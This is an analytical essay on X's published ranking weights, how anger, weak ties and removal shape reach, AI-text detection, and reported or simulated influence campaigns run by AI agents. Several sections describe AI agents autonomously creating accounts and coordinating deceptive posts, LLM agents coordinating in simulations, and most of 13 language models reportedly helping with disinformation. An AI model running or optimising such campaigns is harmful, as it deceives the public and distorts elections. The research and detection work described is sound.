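X has published code for its For You feed several times in 2026. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reported that the January release did little to help outsiders understand how X works. The 13 August version is more informative because it includes the weights X uses in practice, as the Russian news article *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026) noted. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, based on an AI-assisted reading of the August code, describes what happens when someone opens the feed.

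The system first gathers a few thousand candidate posts. A component called Thunder supplies recent posts from accounts the viewer follows. Another, Phoenix, searches for promising posts from other accounts, using the viewer's recent engagement and what it has learned about the viewer. If Petra often replies to posts about public transport, Phoenix might pick out Mira's complaint. A single model then ranks the posts from both sources together, according to the notes accompanying X's code (X, 2026).

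For each candidate, the model predicts how likely this particular viewer is to take each of about sixty actions, such as liking the post, replying to it or reporting it. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ wₐ · pₐ

Here pₐ is the predicted probability of action a, and wₐ is its weight. A like has a weight of 0.5, a reply 5, copying the link 20 and a report −234. For viewing time, the model predicts seconds instead of a probability, and each predicted second adds 0.004.

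The formula applies these weights to predictions, not to counts, so some users were wrong to conclude that one report cancels 468 likes. Rare actions need large weights to affect the score at all. Because the formula doesn't count comments, fake ones add nothing to the score directly, though they might influence the predictions.

The system then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow by 0.75. When two users follow each other, the reply weight for their original posts rises from 5 to 20. The table applies these rules to three versions of Mira's complaint, using invented probabilities and only three of the actions.

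| Version | Like | Reply | Report | Score if Petra doesn't follow Mira | If she does | If they follow each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 4% | 0.5% | 0.001% | 0.032 | 0.043 | 0.118 |
| Angry | 3% | 1.5% | 0.01% | 0.050 | 0.067 | 0.292 |
| Angry and offensive | 3% | 1.5% | 0.03% | 0.015 | 0.020 | 0.245 |

With these numbers, an angry post from a stranger scores higher than a calm post from an account Petra follows, but lower than a calm post from an account that follows her back. Anger raises the score because it triples the chance of a reply, but this advantage shrinks or disappears if anger also makes Petra more likely to report the post. If the chance of a report rises from 1 in 10,000 to 3 in 10,000, the angry post scores lower than the calm one, unless Petra and Mira follow each other.

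Ragebait seems well suited to this formula, since its main advantage in the study of Japanese posts on X was in replies and quote posts. If the ranking system shows such a post to more people because they are likely to argue with it, the post can spread without followers sharing it.

Finally, the system makes the feed more varied and removes posts that break its visibility rules. A second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, a third keeps 43.75%, and later ones keep less, down to a minimum of 25%. Another step penalizes posts that are too similar, so several accounts making the same complaint would partly compete for places in Petra's feed. The system selects 50 posts and shows 35, which leaves room to drop some in the last checks.

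### What a new account gains and loses

The August code can lift a post to around 15th or 16th place in a feed if its author has fewer than 1,000 followers and the post has had fewer than 1,000 impressions (times it appeared in someone's feed). This gives an account with no followers a chance to be seen, which it would not have if posts spread only to followers.

The help is limited, though. The system lifts only one such post per feed, so a campaign's accounts compete with every other small account whose posts could be shown to the same viewer. It also stops lifting a post after 1,000 impressions, which would produce about two shares at the sharing rate in the Facebook link experiment. After that, the post's placement depends on its score.

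Besides the 0.75 multiplier, X applies 26 extra visibility checks to posts from accounts the viewer doesn't follow, so a post can appear in a follower's feed but not in a stranger's. One check uses a spam classifier that X has tuned to catch as much spam as possible, even though it will also catch some innocent posts. These checks hinder scattered new accounts more than established ones, because nearly everyone the new accounts hope to reach is a stranger. A model trained on past behaviour probably also favours authors whose earlier posts drew replies.

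*Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2026) found that in Twitter's ranked feed in early 2023, accounts verified under the old system, such as businesses and government officials, got less exposure than unverified accounts or those that paid for verification. Gauthier and colleagues likewise found that X's ranking demoted posts by traditional media. This leaves more room for other accounts, but an unverified account can still have a large, loyal following, so the finding is weak evidence about accounts with no audience.

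The published rules allow a new account to reach strangers, but they don't make it likely for any given post. Typical Burke Institute posts received few views, which is consistent with this.

### Do ranked feeds contain more anger?

Researchers can't tell from the weights alone whether angry posts get higher scores, because the scores also depend on the model's predictions. They have to compare real feeds.

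In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 US Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). For each user, they collected the first ten tweets in the ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order on several measures, including how angry the author seemed and how angry the tweet made them feel.

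Tweets in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 standard deviations more anger, about twice the increase for sadness (0.22) or anxiety (0.23). Among political tweets, the increase in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Readers felt angrier too, but by less: 0.27 standard deviations for all tweets and 0.37 for political ones. These figures are differences in average ratings, so 0.47 does not mean that the ranked feed had 47% more angry tweets.

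Ratings by the language model GPT-4 gave similar results. This makes it less likely that the users simply misread the authors' emotions.

For each tweet, the team also asked users whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Users rated tweets from the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those from the chronological feed (by 0.06 standard deviations), but they rated the ranked feed's political tweets lower (by 0.18). Users were apparently engaging with political posts they would rather not have seen.

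Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the ten tweets each user said they most wanted. It contained less anger and less hostility towards the user's own political side than the ranked feed, but about as much hostility towards the other side. Ranking posts by what users say they want might therefore reduce the reach of many angry posts, but not of those that attack the other side.

The comparison between each user's ranked feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts the same user followed is much better evidence that ranking favours anger than a correlation between angry wording and retweets. A taste for following angry people can't explain why the ranked feed was angrier. But the ranked feed both reordered posts from followed accounts and added posts from strangers. The extra anger could have come mostly from followed accounts, in which case ranking's preference for anger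 would do little to help an unknown account.

The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. Twitter's ranking system used ten predicted actions in April 2023 and X's now uses about sixty, so the size of the effect may have changed.

*Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) later found a similar pattern by comparing the two feeds X showed each of 1,120 synthetic accounts in 2024. The For You feed contained significantly more toxic, polarizing and political posts than the feed of followed accounts. It did not contain significantly more high-reach posts, so the extra toxicity probably didn't come just from showing posts that were already popular. Toxicity isn't the same as anger, however, and synthetic accounts may not engage with posts as people do.

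Ranking systems may also show posts to people who disagree with them. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a study of 715 X users who completed a survey about their personal values. The For You algorithm was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them. The researchers attribute this to engagement, since people often react to content that offends them.

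When people shared posts themselves, moral-emotional tweets about gun control and climate change gained more retweets from the author's own side than from the other side. A ranking system that counts hostile replies as engagement could also show the same tweets to political opponents. But those opponents may be the people least likely to share them, except to mock them, so the extra views may not lead to many shares.

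### Experiments that change the feed

Audits show what feeds contain, and experiments that change people's feeds can show how the content affects them. However, the main experiments on X measured attitudes and behaviour, not how widely posts spread.

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2024), Piccardi and colleagues changed the order of posts on X for a week without the company's help. Participants installed a browser extension that identified posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes or hostility towards political opponents. The extension showed some participants more of these posts and others fewer. The team measured participants' emotions and their affective polarization, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other.

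Using an extension to rerank posts in participants' own feeds changed their affective polarization. This is evidence that order alone can matter, even when the same accounts are posting. It doesn't show whether X's own ranking has the same effect, since X doesn't try to raise or lower partisan hostility in this way.

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues tested X's ranking without altering it. They randomly assigned US users to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on affective polarization.

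The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Piccardi and colleagues deliberately changed the amount of hostility people saw, whereas switching to X's ranked feed changes many things at once, and hostility may be a small part of the difference.

Gauthier and colleagues found that after switching to the ranked feed, 11.7% of participants followed at least one of the conservative accounts the team tracked, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People who switched the ranking off didn't unfollow such accounts, which may be why switching it off had no comparable effect on their views. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram also found no effect on political attitudes when researchers replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one.

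Ranking can therefore create ties as well as bypass them. Suppose For You shows Petra one of Mira's posts, and Petra follows Mira. They now have a weak tie, and Mira's next post reaches Petra as a post from an account she follows. Someone who later studied the network might conclude that the tie explained Mira's reach, when the reach had come first. The experiment didn't test whether new or automated accounts gain followers this way, and the accounts people started following often belonged to political activists, who may already have been well known.

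### A network that spread without followers

Meta's *Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes about 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Uganda, that posed as charities and animal-rescue organizations. They asked for donations from people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia, Canada and the European Union. The accounts posted distressing videos, sometimes with the same animals or footage on many accounts at once. According to Meta, the videos spread organically, and the network didn't depend on follows or direct messages to reach strangers.

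This is close to what the argument for scattered accounts predicts, but the emotion was distress rather than anger, and the aim was to collect money rather than change political views. Meta doesn't describe the accounts as automated or give figures for how many people saw the videos. The example therefore shows that distribution without ties is possible, but not that it is common or that AI improves it.

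It also suggests that the emotions that do well in ranked feeds may not be the ones people like to forward. Berger and Milkman found that sad articles were less likely to make the New York Times' most e-mailed list. People may watch a video of an injured dog to the end but not send it to a friend. Such a video can still spread if the ranking system counts viewing time, as X's does to a small extent. Meta doesn't say which signals helped these videos on Instagram.

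Viewing time may soon matter more on X as well. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported in October that the company was developing models to better predict how long people view a post and whether they finish reading it. This could help long, absorbing complaints more than furious one-liners that people answer without reading properly, but its effect on feeds is still uncertain.

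### What remains of the weak tie

On a feed like For You, a weak tie is a poor predictor of whether a post will reach strangers, because a post no longer needs a tie to reach a viewer. A stranger's post can even rank above one from a followed account if the viewer seems more likely to respond to it. For an operator with many new accounts, the predicted response of strangers matters more than the accounts' position in the network.

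Even when a post crosses a weak tie, the tie does less to spread it than it did in a chronological feed. X multiplies the scores of reposts from followed accounts by 0.75, the same factor it applies to posts from strangers. If Tom shares Mira's complaint, his share can make it a candidate for Petra's feed, but X reduces its score, which it wouldn't do to a post Tom wrote himself. If Petra rarely responds to Tom, the model may rank the complaint too low for her to see it.

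Ranking would also distort any repeat of the Weibo study today. Suppose reposts between users who follow each other have an average tie strength of 0.10, whether the post is angry or joyful, and reposts of strangers' posts have a tie strength of 0. If strangers' posts supplied by the feed account for 30% of angry reposts and 10% of joyful ones, the average tie strength is 0.07 for anger and 0.09 for joy. Anger would appear to cross weaker ties even though people treated both emotions the same way. Researchers could avoid this error only if they knew how each post had reached the person who shared it.

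Ties still affect ranking. When a user follows an account, its original posts avoid the 0.75 multiplier and the 26 extra checks, and when the two follow each other, the posts' scores can rise a great deal. X introduced the boost for mutual followers in July 2026, as Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*. That month, X also fixed a fault that may have been filling the main feed with posts from accounts people didn't follow, according to MediaPost's *X: Fixed Coding Glitch May Make App Less Of A 'Battleground'* (2026). Both changes favour accounts that already have relationships with their readers, which puts a campaign's new accounts at a disadvantage. A platform can therefore change how much ties matter within a few weeks, even if people respond to anger as they did before.

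## How seeds, sharing and removal combine into total reach

A post gets views from the accounts that first publish it, called seeds, and from people who share it. Let E be the number of first exposures, which are views of the seeds' own posts. The reproduction number, R, is the average number of further exposures that one exposure leads to. If 0.2% of viewers share Mira's complaint and each share gets 150 views, R is 0.002 × 150 = 0.3.

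The first exposures lead to E·R more, those lead to E·R², and so on. The total is

T = E + ER + ER² + ER³ + …

Multiplying both sides by R gives the same series without its first term, so T − RT = E, and therefore

T = E / (1 − R)

This works only if R is below 1. Otherwise each round of exposures is at least as large as the last, and the post keeps spreading until there are no new people to reach.

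### Two campaigns with the same first exposures

In this invented example, one campaign has 1,000 automated accounts that each reach 20 people, and another has 10 established accounts that each reach 2,000. Both have 20,000 first exposures. The table shows what happens if anger makes people one-fifth more likely to share.

| R without anger | R with anger | Total without anger | Total with anger | Increase |
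|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 28,600 | 31,250 | 9% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 25% |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 400% |

Anger therefore matters greatly only when a post is already close to spreading by itself. An operator could match anger's effect with 9% more first exposures at an R of 0.3, but would need five times as many first exposures at an R of 0.8.

The effect in the last row would be easy to see in real data. Five times as many people would see the post and each would be 20% more likely to share it, so it would get six times as many reposts. But the combined estimate from 27 studies was only about 12% more sharing for each moral-emotional word, or about 40% more for three. So either most posts have an R well below 0.8, or moral-emotional language raises each viewer's chance of sharing by much less than 20%. At an R of 0.3, a post that gets 12% more reposts gets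 only about 4% more exposures.

The comparison also assumes that both campaigns have the same R from the start. If people are half as willing to share a post directly from an automated account, the total becomes E × (1 + R₁ / (1 − R)), where R₁ is the lower value of R at that first step. With R at 0.3 and R₁ at 0.15, the automated campaign gets about 24,300 exposures instead of 28,600. With R at 0.8 and R₁ at 0.4, it gets 60,000 instead of 100,000. The loss is larger when R is high, which is also when anger would add the most exposures.

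The formula also ignores saturation. As a post spreads, more of its views go to people who have already seen it, so R falls and the number of people reached is smaller than the number of exposures. The formula also treats all users and posts as equal, although a few posts that spread well can account for most of a campaign's reach. Suppose half of a campaign's 20,000 first exposures go to posts with an R of 0 and half to posts with an R of 0.8. The average R is 0.4, for which the formula gives about 33,000 exposures. In fact the first group of posts produces 10,000 exposures and the second produces 50,000, for a total of 60,000.

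### What removal changes

If a platform deletes the automated accounts after they have received only half the views they would otherwise get, E falls from 20,000 to 10,000 and the total halves, whatever R is. If it also deletes the posts and people's shares of them, R falls too. With R at 0.8, halving E reduces the total from 100,000 to 50,000. Lowering R to 0.6 as well reduces it to 25,000.

The scattered campaign loses only 20 first exposures for each account removed, while the other campaign loses 2,000. This protects the scattered campaign only if the platform has to find its accounts one at a time, and when accounts work together, finding one can lead the platform to others.

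The timing of removal matters because most sharing happens soon after a post appears. For *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) collected 1.07 million messages from 195 public channels on the messaging service Telegram, most of which cover international conflicts. Half of all forwards came within about two hours of the original post, and 90% within about 22 hours. Deleting posts after a day would have prevented fewer than a tenth of the forwards.

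*Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure* (2025) suggests that platforms have more time. It estimates that removing illegal content within one day significantly reduces exposure, and that removal is futile after 46 days. Takedown delays differed widely among the five platforms it covers. Late removal prevents more exposure to content that circulates for weeks than to a single angry post, so even a one-day deadline may be too slow for the post. Legal deadlines also usually start when someone reports the content, so they don't count the time before anyone notices it. An angry complaint about bus fares is also legal, so a platform would need another reason to remove it, such as the use of fake accounts.

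### How well detection works

Platforms can't rely on users to spot AI-written posts. SMC España's *Las personas apenas distinguen los mensajes políticos generados por IA* (2026) describes a study in which 1,122 people compared real posts about the 2024 US presidential debate with AI-generated ones. They identified the AI posts in 58.6% of comparisons, not much better than guessing. They also tended to attribute negative posts to people and positive ones to AI, so an angry automated account may arouse less suspicion than a cheerful one.

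Software can do much better. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested four AI-text detectors. The best, a commercial product called Pangram, had error rates close to zero, and its performance largely held up on passages under 50 words. The other detectors were less consistent on short passages, which is a drawback for social media. Pangram was the only one to keep false alarms to 0.5% of human-written texts without missing much AI writing. Even that rate would mean 5,000 false alarms among a million human-written posts. The test dates from August 2025, so it doesn't cover the newest models.

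Many ordinary people use AI to write, so an AI-written post isn't necessarily part of a campaign. Researchers therefore look for patterns across many posts. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) inserted GPT-written messages into real streams of posts, scored each message with a detector, and combined the scores by user, topic and time. The combined scores revealed clear patterns from the artificial campaigns.

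Combining a detector's scores across many posts helps because errors average out. Suppose a mediocre detector flags 70% of AI-written posts and 10% of human ones. One flag is weak evidence. But among 100 posts on a topic within an hour, we'd expect about 10 flags if people wrote them all and about 70 if AI did. *Lost in Transformation*, an earlier study, likewise found that unreliable classifiers can still reveal a campaign if it spreads a lot of artificial content at once.

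Grimme also applied the method to posts about the 2024 US presidential election and found increasing AI-generated content and coordinated activity. This finding is harder to interpret, because nobody knows which of those posts belonged to campaigns. The Weizenbaum Institute, a German research centre, points out that repeatedly sharing similar content at the same time doesn't prove an intent to manipulate, and that researchers can study only the campaigns someone has detected.

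Antonakaki and Ioannidis avoided the first problem by adding fictional AI-written campaigns to their real Telegram data, so they knew exactly which channels belonged to each campaign. Their most successful detector compared the meaning of posts. When set to catch 80% of a campaign's channels, it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels for campaigns that posted often, but 16.6% for one quiet campaign.

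At a false-alarm rate of 16.6%, the detector wrongly flagged about 32 of the 195 ordinary channels while catching eight of the campaign's ten. It wrongly flagged about 30% of channels offering alternative views of geopolitics and none of the Israeli ones, though some of these groups were small. A platform that deleted every flagged channel would silence many real ones and harm some political communities much more than others, so it would probably have to accept missing some quiet campaigns. But campaigns that post less also create fewer first exposures, so the hardest ones to find should tend to have a smaller E.

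### What simulated campaigns show

Researchers can't ethically run large deceptive campaigns on real people, so they simulate them. The results depend heavily on the rules they choose.

In *Quantifying the vulnerabilities of the online public square to adversarial manipulation tactics*, Truong, Lou and colleagues (2024) built a model from a network of about 10,000 real Twitter accounts and added fake accounts that post only low-quality content. At each step, a user either writes a new message or reshares one from their feed. Users are more likely to reshare messages that are appealing, recent and already popular with the accounts they follow.

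The team compared how much three tactics lowered the average quality of the messages in people's feeds. Getting real users to follow the fake accounts lowered it most. When each user had a 10% chance of following each fake account, average quality fell to less than half its normal level. It fell to just under 70% of normal when the fake accounts' posts got 64 times the usual exposure, and to about 70% when all their posts were as appealing as possible.

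Anger would presumably work by making posts more appealing. In the preprint by Truong and colleagues, the formula for ordinary posts gives an average appeal of one-sixth of the maximum. The fake accounts' posts had the maximum appeal, about six times that average. This is a far bigger advantage than any study has found for anger, but it did less damage than gaining followers.

The comparison isn't entirely fair, though, because the team tested this tactic with a 10% chance that a user would follow each fake account, and the other two with a 1% chance. There were about 500 fake accounts, or 5% of the number of real ones. At 10%, the average user follows 50 of them on top of about 180 real accounts, which few campaigns could hope to achieve, compared with about five at 1%.

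Followers also matter in the model by design, because users see only posts shared by accounts they follow. On a feed that recommends strangers' posts, an account without followers could do better. The model also uses simple contagion and measures feed quality rather than a campaign's reach, so it can't be used to estimate how many people would see a particular angry post.

Fake accounts did more damage when random users followed them than when users with many followers did. When the followers were popular users, the low-quality posts crowded into the same few feeds and competed for shares. This supports scattering the accounts, provided that real people follow them.

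Truong and colleagues also counted how many accounts saw each message. Exposures outnumbered reshares by roughly ten to one but grew more slowly. For the fake accounts' posts, doubling reshares increased exposures by only about 74%. This may be because the people who share a popular post have many followers in common, a kind of saturation that the formula leaves out.

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated a larger campaign, with 1,000 AI-controlled operators among 10,000 AI-controlled civilians. They ran each simulation with and without the operators. About half of the civilians came into contact with an operator's account, but civilians relayed little of the material, which suggests a large E and a small R. But the paper also gives a high figure for reach through civilians, so it's unclear how much of the contact was second-hand.

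The civilians' opinions moved in the direction the campaign wanted, by between 0.13 and 0.34 points on a ten-point scale. This is close to an assumption of the model, because whenever a civilian sees a relevant post, a second AI model rates how persuasive it is and a fixed rule shifts the civilian's opinion accordingly. With one operator for every ten civilians, some movement was almost inevitable. Olejnik and colleagues say explicitly that their results don't estimate persuasion in the real world.

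*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) examined whether AI accounts can coordinate without people directing them. It simulated 40 ordinary agents and 10 campaign agents that shared the goal of promoting a candidate and a hashtag. In one version the campaign agents knew only this goal, in a second they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they regularly agreed on a strategy.

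The average cascade grew from 3.84 posts in the first version to 4.26 in the second and 4.56 in the third. More than half of that gain came from the agents simply knowing who their teammates were. Ordinary agents reshared each campaign post an average of 0.75 times in the first version and 1.19 times in the third. Coordination brought more shares, but the audience didn't become more diverse.

The agents worked out how to cooperate, but amplifying the hashtag was part of their instructions. Campaign agents made up a fifth of the network, and half of the ordinary agents already agreed with the campaign's message. The cascades also include the campaign agents' own posts, which don't count as reach. With just three runs of 50 agents, the study is better evidence that AI accounts can coordinate than of how far their posts would spread.

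Simulated audiences may also share more readily than real ones. Antonakaki and Ioannidis built an AI copy of their Telegram network and compared it with what the real channels did next. Among forwarded messages, 3.2% reached at least four channels in the simulation, but only 1.1% did in reality. The AI channels tended to pick the same items, so a simulation like this would overestimate R.

When the team added a campaign to the simulated network, ordinary channels hardly ever forwarded its posts, but they repeated its claims in their own posts between 24 and 50 times in each week-long run. If real people do the same, counting reposts will miss part of a campaign's influence. When no channel followed the campaign, no ordinary channel repeated its claims, but the simulation's rules made this almost certain because the campaign's posts never appeared in their feeds.

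### Is attention the real limit?

So far, we have assumed that an operator can raise E by adding accounts. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) challenged this kind of assumption, arguing that people could already find far more misinformation than they consumed, so making more of it should have little effect. Similarly, in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation*, Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) describe the belief that average exposure to problematic content is high as a common misperception about social media.

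If attention is the limit, new accounts mostly take views from each other. Suppose the operator doubles the number of automated accounts from 1,000 to 2,000, and the average number of views per account falls from 20 to 12. E rises only from 20,000 to 24,000. In the extreme case, where total views are fixed, E doesn't rise at all. The modest effect of flooding in the model by Truong and colleagues is consistent with this.

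A campaign doesn't need most of its posts to succeed. If each post has a 1 in 10,000 chance of spreading widely, 100 posts have about a 1% chance of producing at least one success, and 10,000 posts have a 63% chance. Schroeder and colleagues partly attribute the weakness of Russia's 2016 Twitter operation to the cost and slow pace of human work, and argue that AI could remove these limits. *Coordinated online manipulation in the era of generative AI* cites a test in which most of 13 language models broadly complied with requests to help with disinformation operations.

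But this calculation assumes that a post's chance of success doesn't depend on how many people see it. Suppose instead that one post in 1,000 is unusually good, with an R of 0.95, and all the others have an R of 0.2. If an operator divides 20,000 first exposures among 10 posts, probably none of the posts will be good. If the operator divides them among 10,000 posts, about ten will be good, but each of those will get only two first exposures and about 40 exposures in all. The average total is about 25,400 exposures either way.

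More attempts increase reach only if the posts that do well then get more attention. If the ten good posts received half of the 20,000 first exposures, the total would rise to more than 210,000. The operator could test posts to find the good ones, but this takes many views. A ranking system might find them without such tests, since it already identifies posts that people respond to.

Producing posts in bulk helps an automated campaign most when a ranking system promotes the few that take off, but even then the advantage is smaller than it seems. Ordinary people already publish enormous numbers of angry posts, and the ranking system promotes some of those too. Ten thousand automated posts add little to that supply unless the operator wants a particular story to spread. People running a campaign by hand can also wait for an angry post to take off and then promote it, without writing thousands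 that fail.

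## The recorded reach of AI-run and human-run campaigns

Most of what we know about the reach of real campaigns comes from reports by the platforms and AI companies that shut them down.

### Four measures of reach

Investigators usually count followers, views, shares by real users, or pickup outside social media.

Follower counts are the easiest measure of reach to collect, but a follower may never see a particular post and may not be a person. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes about 70 fake news sites run by a French advertising agency, each with its own account on X. The accounts' early followers included fake personas.

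Views are a closer measure of reach, but operators can fake those too. A platform for manipulating Malaysian politics, sold by an Istanbul technology company, let users set how many artificial views a target should get. Anthropic saw a request for a million views in support of the prime minister.

Shares show that a post has spread beyond the campaign's own accounts if real people did the sharing. In 2020, the pro-Chinese network Spamouflage Dragon had hundreds of accounts on YouTube, Facebook and Twitter, but according to *The Breakout Scale* (Nimmo, 2020), every reaction to its posts came from other accounts in the network.

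Pickup means that someone else, such as a newspaper or a politician, repeats the story. Platform statistics miss much of this repetition. *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (Jackson and Hendrix, 2026) discusses a Clemson University study that followed fabricated stories about Ukraine's president from social media into Google searches. Someone who searches for a story has at least noticed it, which isn't true of everyone who scrolls past a post.

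Chatbots are a newer way for a campaign's claims to spread. In October 2026, a Russia-linked video falsely accused James Talarico, a US Senate candidate in Texas, of misconduct. Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its claims, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*. The video's view count doesn't include people who got the story from these tools.

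### The Breakout Scale

Because these measures are hard to compare, Nimmo proposed grading campaigns by the boundaries their messages cross. A campaign first introduces its message in a community. The campaign breaks out when people outside it carry the message somewhere new.

| Category | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One | The message stays in one community on one platform | A Polish operation that posted 15,000 tweets in minutes and faded within hours |
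| Two | It reaches new communities on one platform, or sits on several platforms without breaking out | Spamouflage Dragon |
| Three | It reaches new communities on several platforms | The QAnon conspiracy theory before news coverage |
| Four | Mainstream media report it | A false Iranian story about Qatar's World Cup that Reuters briefly carried |
| Five | A celebrity, politician or other major influencer repeats it | WikiLeaks' offer to host emails that Russian military intelligence had stolen from US Democrats |
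| Six | It leads to a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence | The resignation of senior Democratic officials over those emails |

A campaign's category on the scale depends on where its posts spread, not on how many people see them. In 2017, a Saudi royal adviser's hashtags against Qatar got a lot of traffic, but mostly from people who already supported the Saudi side, so they didn't break out of that group. If a local paper with 50 readers printed Mira's complaint about bus fares, the complaint would reach Category Four.

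This makes the scale a poor measure of total reach but quite a good measure of whether a message leaves the group it started in, which weak ties are supposed to help it do. The scale is less reliable for automated campaigns, because an operator can move from Category One to Category Two just by opening accounts on a second platform, even if nobody reads them. Category Two therefore includes both campaigns that had modest success and campaigns that failed completely on several platforms.

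*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that need to go viral but has limits for others. A campaign to sway a dozen members of a parliament might succeed without leaving Category One.

### The networks Meta removed

In August 2026, Meta published details of the covert networks it had removed from Facebook and Instagram, mainly in the first half of the year. The follower figures count accounts that followed at least one of a network's Pages or Instagram accounts. These are seven of the networks:

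| Origin and main targets | Facebook accounts | Pages | Instagram accounts | Page followers | Instagram followers | Spending on ads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel; France, UK and others | 215 | 4 | 1,044 | 32,500 | 248,000 | $100 |
| France and Spain; France and African countries | 8 | 24 | 6 | 184,200 | 5,400 | $21,400 |
| Iran; Azerbaijan | 15 | 7 | 96 | 23,600 | 77,200 | – |
| Iran; United States | 4 | – | 31 | – | 79,400 | – |
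| Russia; Europe, Middle East and Africa | 16 | 24 | – | 64,600 | – | $27,600 |
| Russia; Hungary | 6 | 4 | – | 15,200 | – | $1,400 |
| Russia; mainly France (Burke Institute) | 7 | 9 | 8 | 200 | 200 | $6,400 |

Meta gives follower counts for twelve networks in all, and six of them had fewer than 18,000 followers across both platforms.

All the networks used generative AI, though some may have used it for little more than profile pictures. This leaves no networks without AI for comparison. If the Israeli network had more followers than the Hungarian one, AI can't be the whole explanation, because both used it.

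The Israeli network, which had the most Instagram accounts, is the closest to the idea of many automated accounts. Its automated accounts wrote AI-generated comments under the posts of a few main accounts to make those posts look popular and increase their reach, a method its operators called "Mother-Child". The network therefore used its automated accounts to concentrate attention, whereas the argument about weak ties implies scattering them through many communities as seeds.

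We can't tell how well this worked. The network's own 1,044 Instagram accounts could make up at most 0.4% of its 248,000 Instagram followers, but the operators could have bought more followers, and Meta doesn't estimate how many were real. There is also no similar network without automated comments to compare it with. Meta thinks the network worked for several clients, so the total may combine separate audiences.

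More accounts didn't mean more followers per account. The Israeli network had about 240 followers per Instagram account, although many of the accounts existed only to comment. The Iranian network aimed at the United States had about 2,600, and the French and Spanish one had about 7,700 followers per Page.

The French and Spanish network also bought far more advertising. If ads had brought in all of both networks' followers, each follower would have cost about 11 cents for the French and Spanish network and $16 for the Burke Institute network. These aren't real prices, because ads can bring views without bringing followers, but the gap shows that ad spending alone is a poor predictor of audience size.

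The Burke Institute campaign also had some of the most elaborate AI content. Its invented analysts and journalists had AI-generated photos and talked to the camera in AI-generated videos. They attracted only about 200 followers on each of Meta's platforms, so convincing personas evidently don't bring an audience by themselves.

The campaign appeared to have almost no audience on Facebook and Instagram, but OpenAI found that its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI rated the campaign at the lower end of Category Three.

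### Campaigns that AI agents ran

Most of these networks still relied on people to run them. In September 2026, a New York Times investigation, *Iran and China Create First-of-Their-Kind Autonomous A.I. Influence Campaigns* (Frenkel, Tan and Volz, 2026), described campaigns that came closer to full automation. It reported that Iran, China and groups in Israel had used AI agents, programs that can operate software and complete tasks by themselves. US officials said the agents handled every stage, from creating accounts to coordinating what they posted. People who knew about the campaigns called them crude.

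The Iranian agents posed as ordinary Americans and spread memes and criticism of the Republican Party. *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), the syndicated version of the article, reports that their accounts have nearly 80,000 followers. These accounts are probably the 79,400-follower network in Meta's report, since the targets, politics and invented personas also match.

If so, the two descriptions differ on how automated it was. The officials describe agents working with little human involvement, while Meta describes operators who used AI for some of their content. Meta also says it hasn't yet seen criminals and influence operators use agents extensively at scale. The 79,400 followers could therefore be one of the best results so far for automated accounts, or a fairly ordinary result for people using AI.

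The operators also tried to reach a larger audience by tagging journalists and politicians and by asking political figures and news outlets to collaborate on content. In Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026), a Meta spokesperson said all these approaches failed. Had they succeeded, the campaign might have reached Category Four or Five on the Breakout Scale.

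IntelEye, a Tel Aviv company founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group, ran the best-documented agent campaign. *NYT: State-backed, private groups used AI agents to manipulate online discourse* (Jerusalem Post, 2026) summarizes what IntelEye's co-founder, Maor Sellek, told the New York Times. The company bought 10,000 social media accounts and put AI agents in charge of them, but only about 1,000 worked. The agents commented on other people's posts to increase engagement, without much success.

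Sellek denied that IntelEye runs influence campaigns and said the work was defensive research into how people could misuse AI models. A US security official described it as a campaign of thousands of accounts that joined discussions of Israel's coming election. The accounts posted both for and against Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu, which could fit either a test or an attempt to stir up argument.

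Sellek's statement that the agents achieved little is weak evidence, because a company accused of manipulating an election has a reason to play down its influence. The number of working accounts is more informative. If nine in ten purchased accounts don't work, each working account costs ten times the advertised price, whether or not anyone sees its posts.

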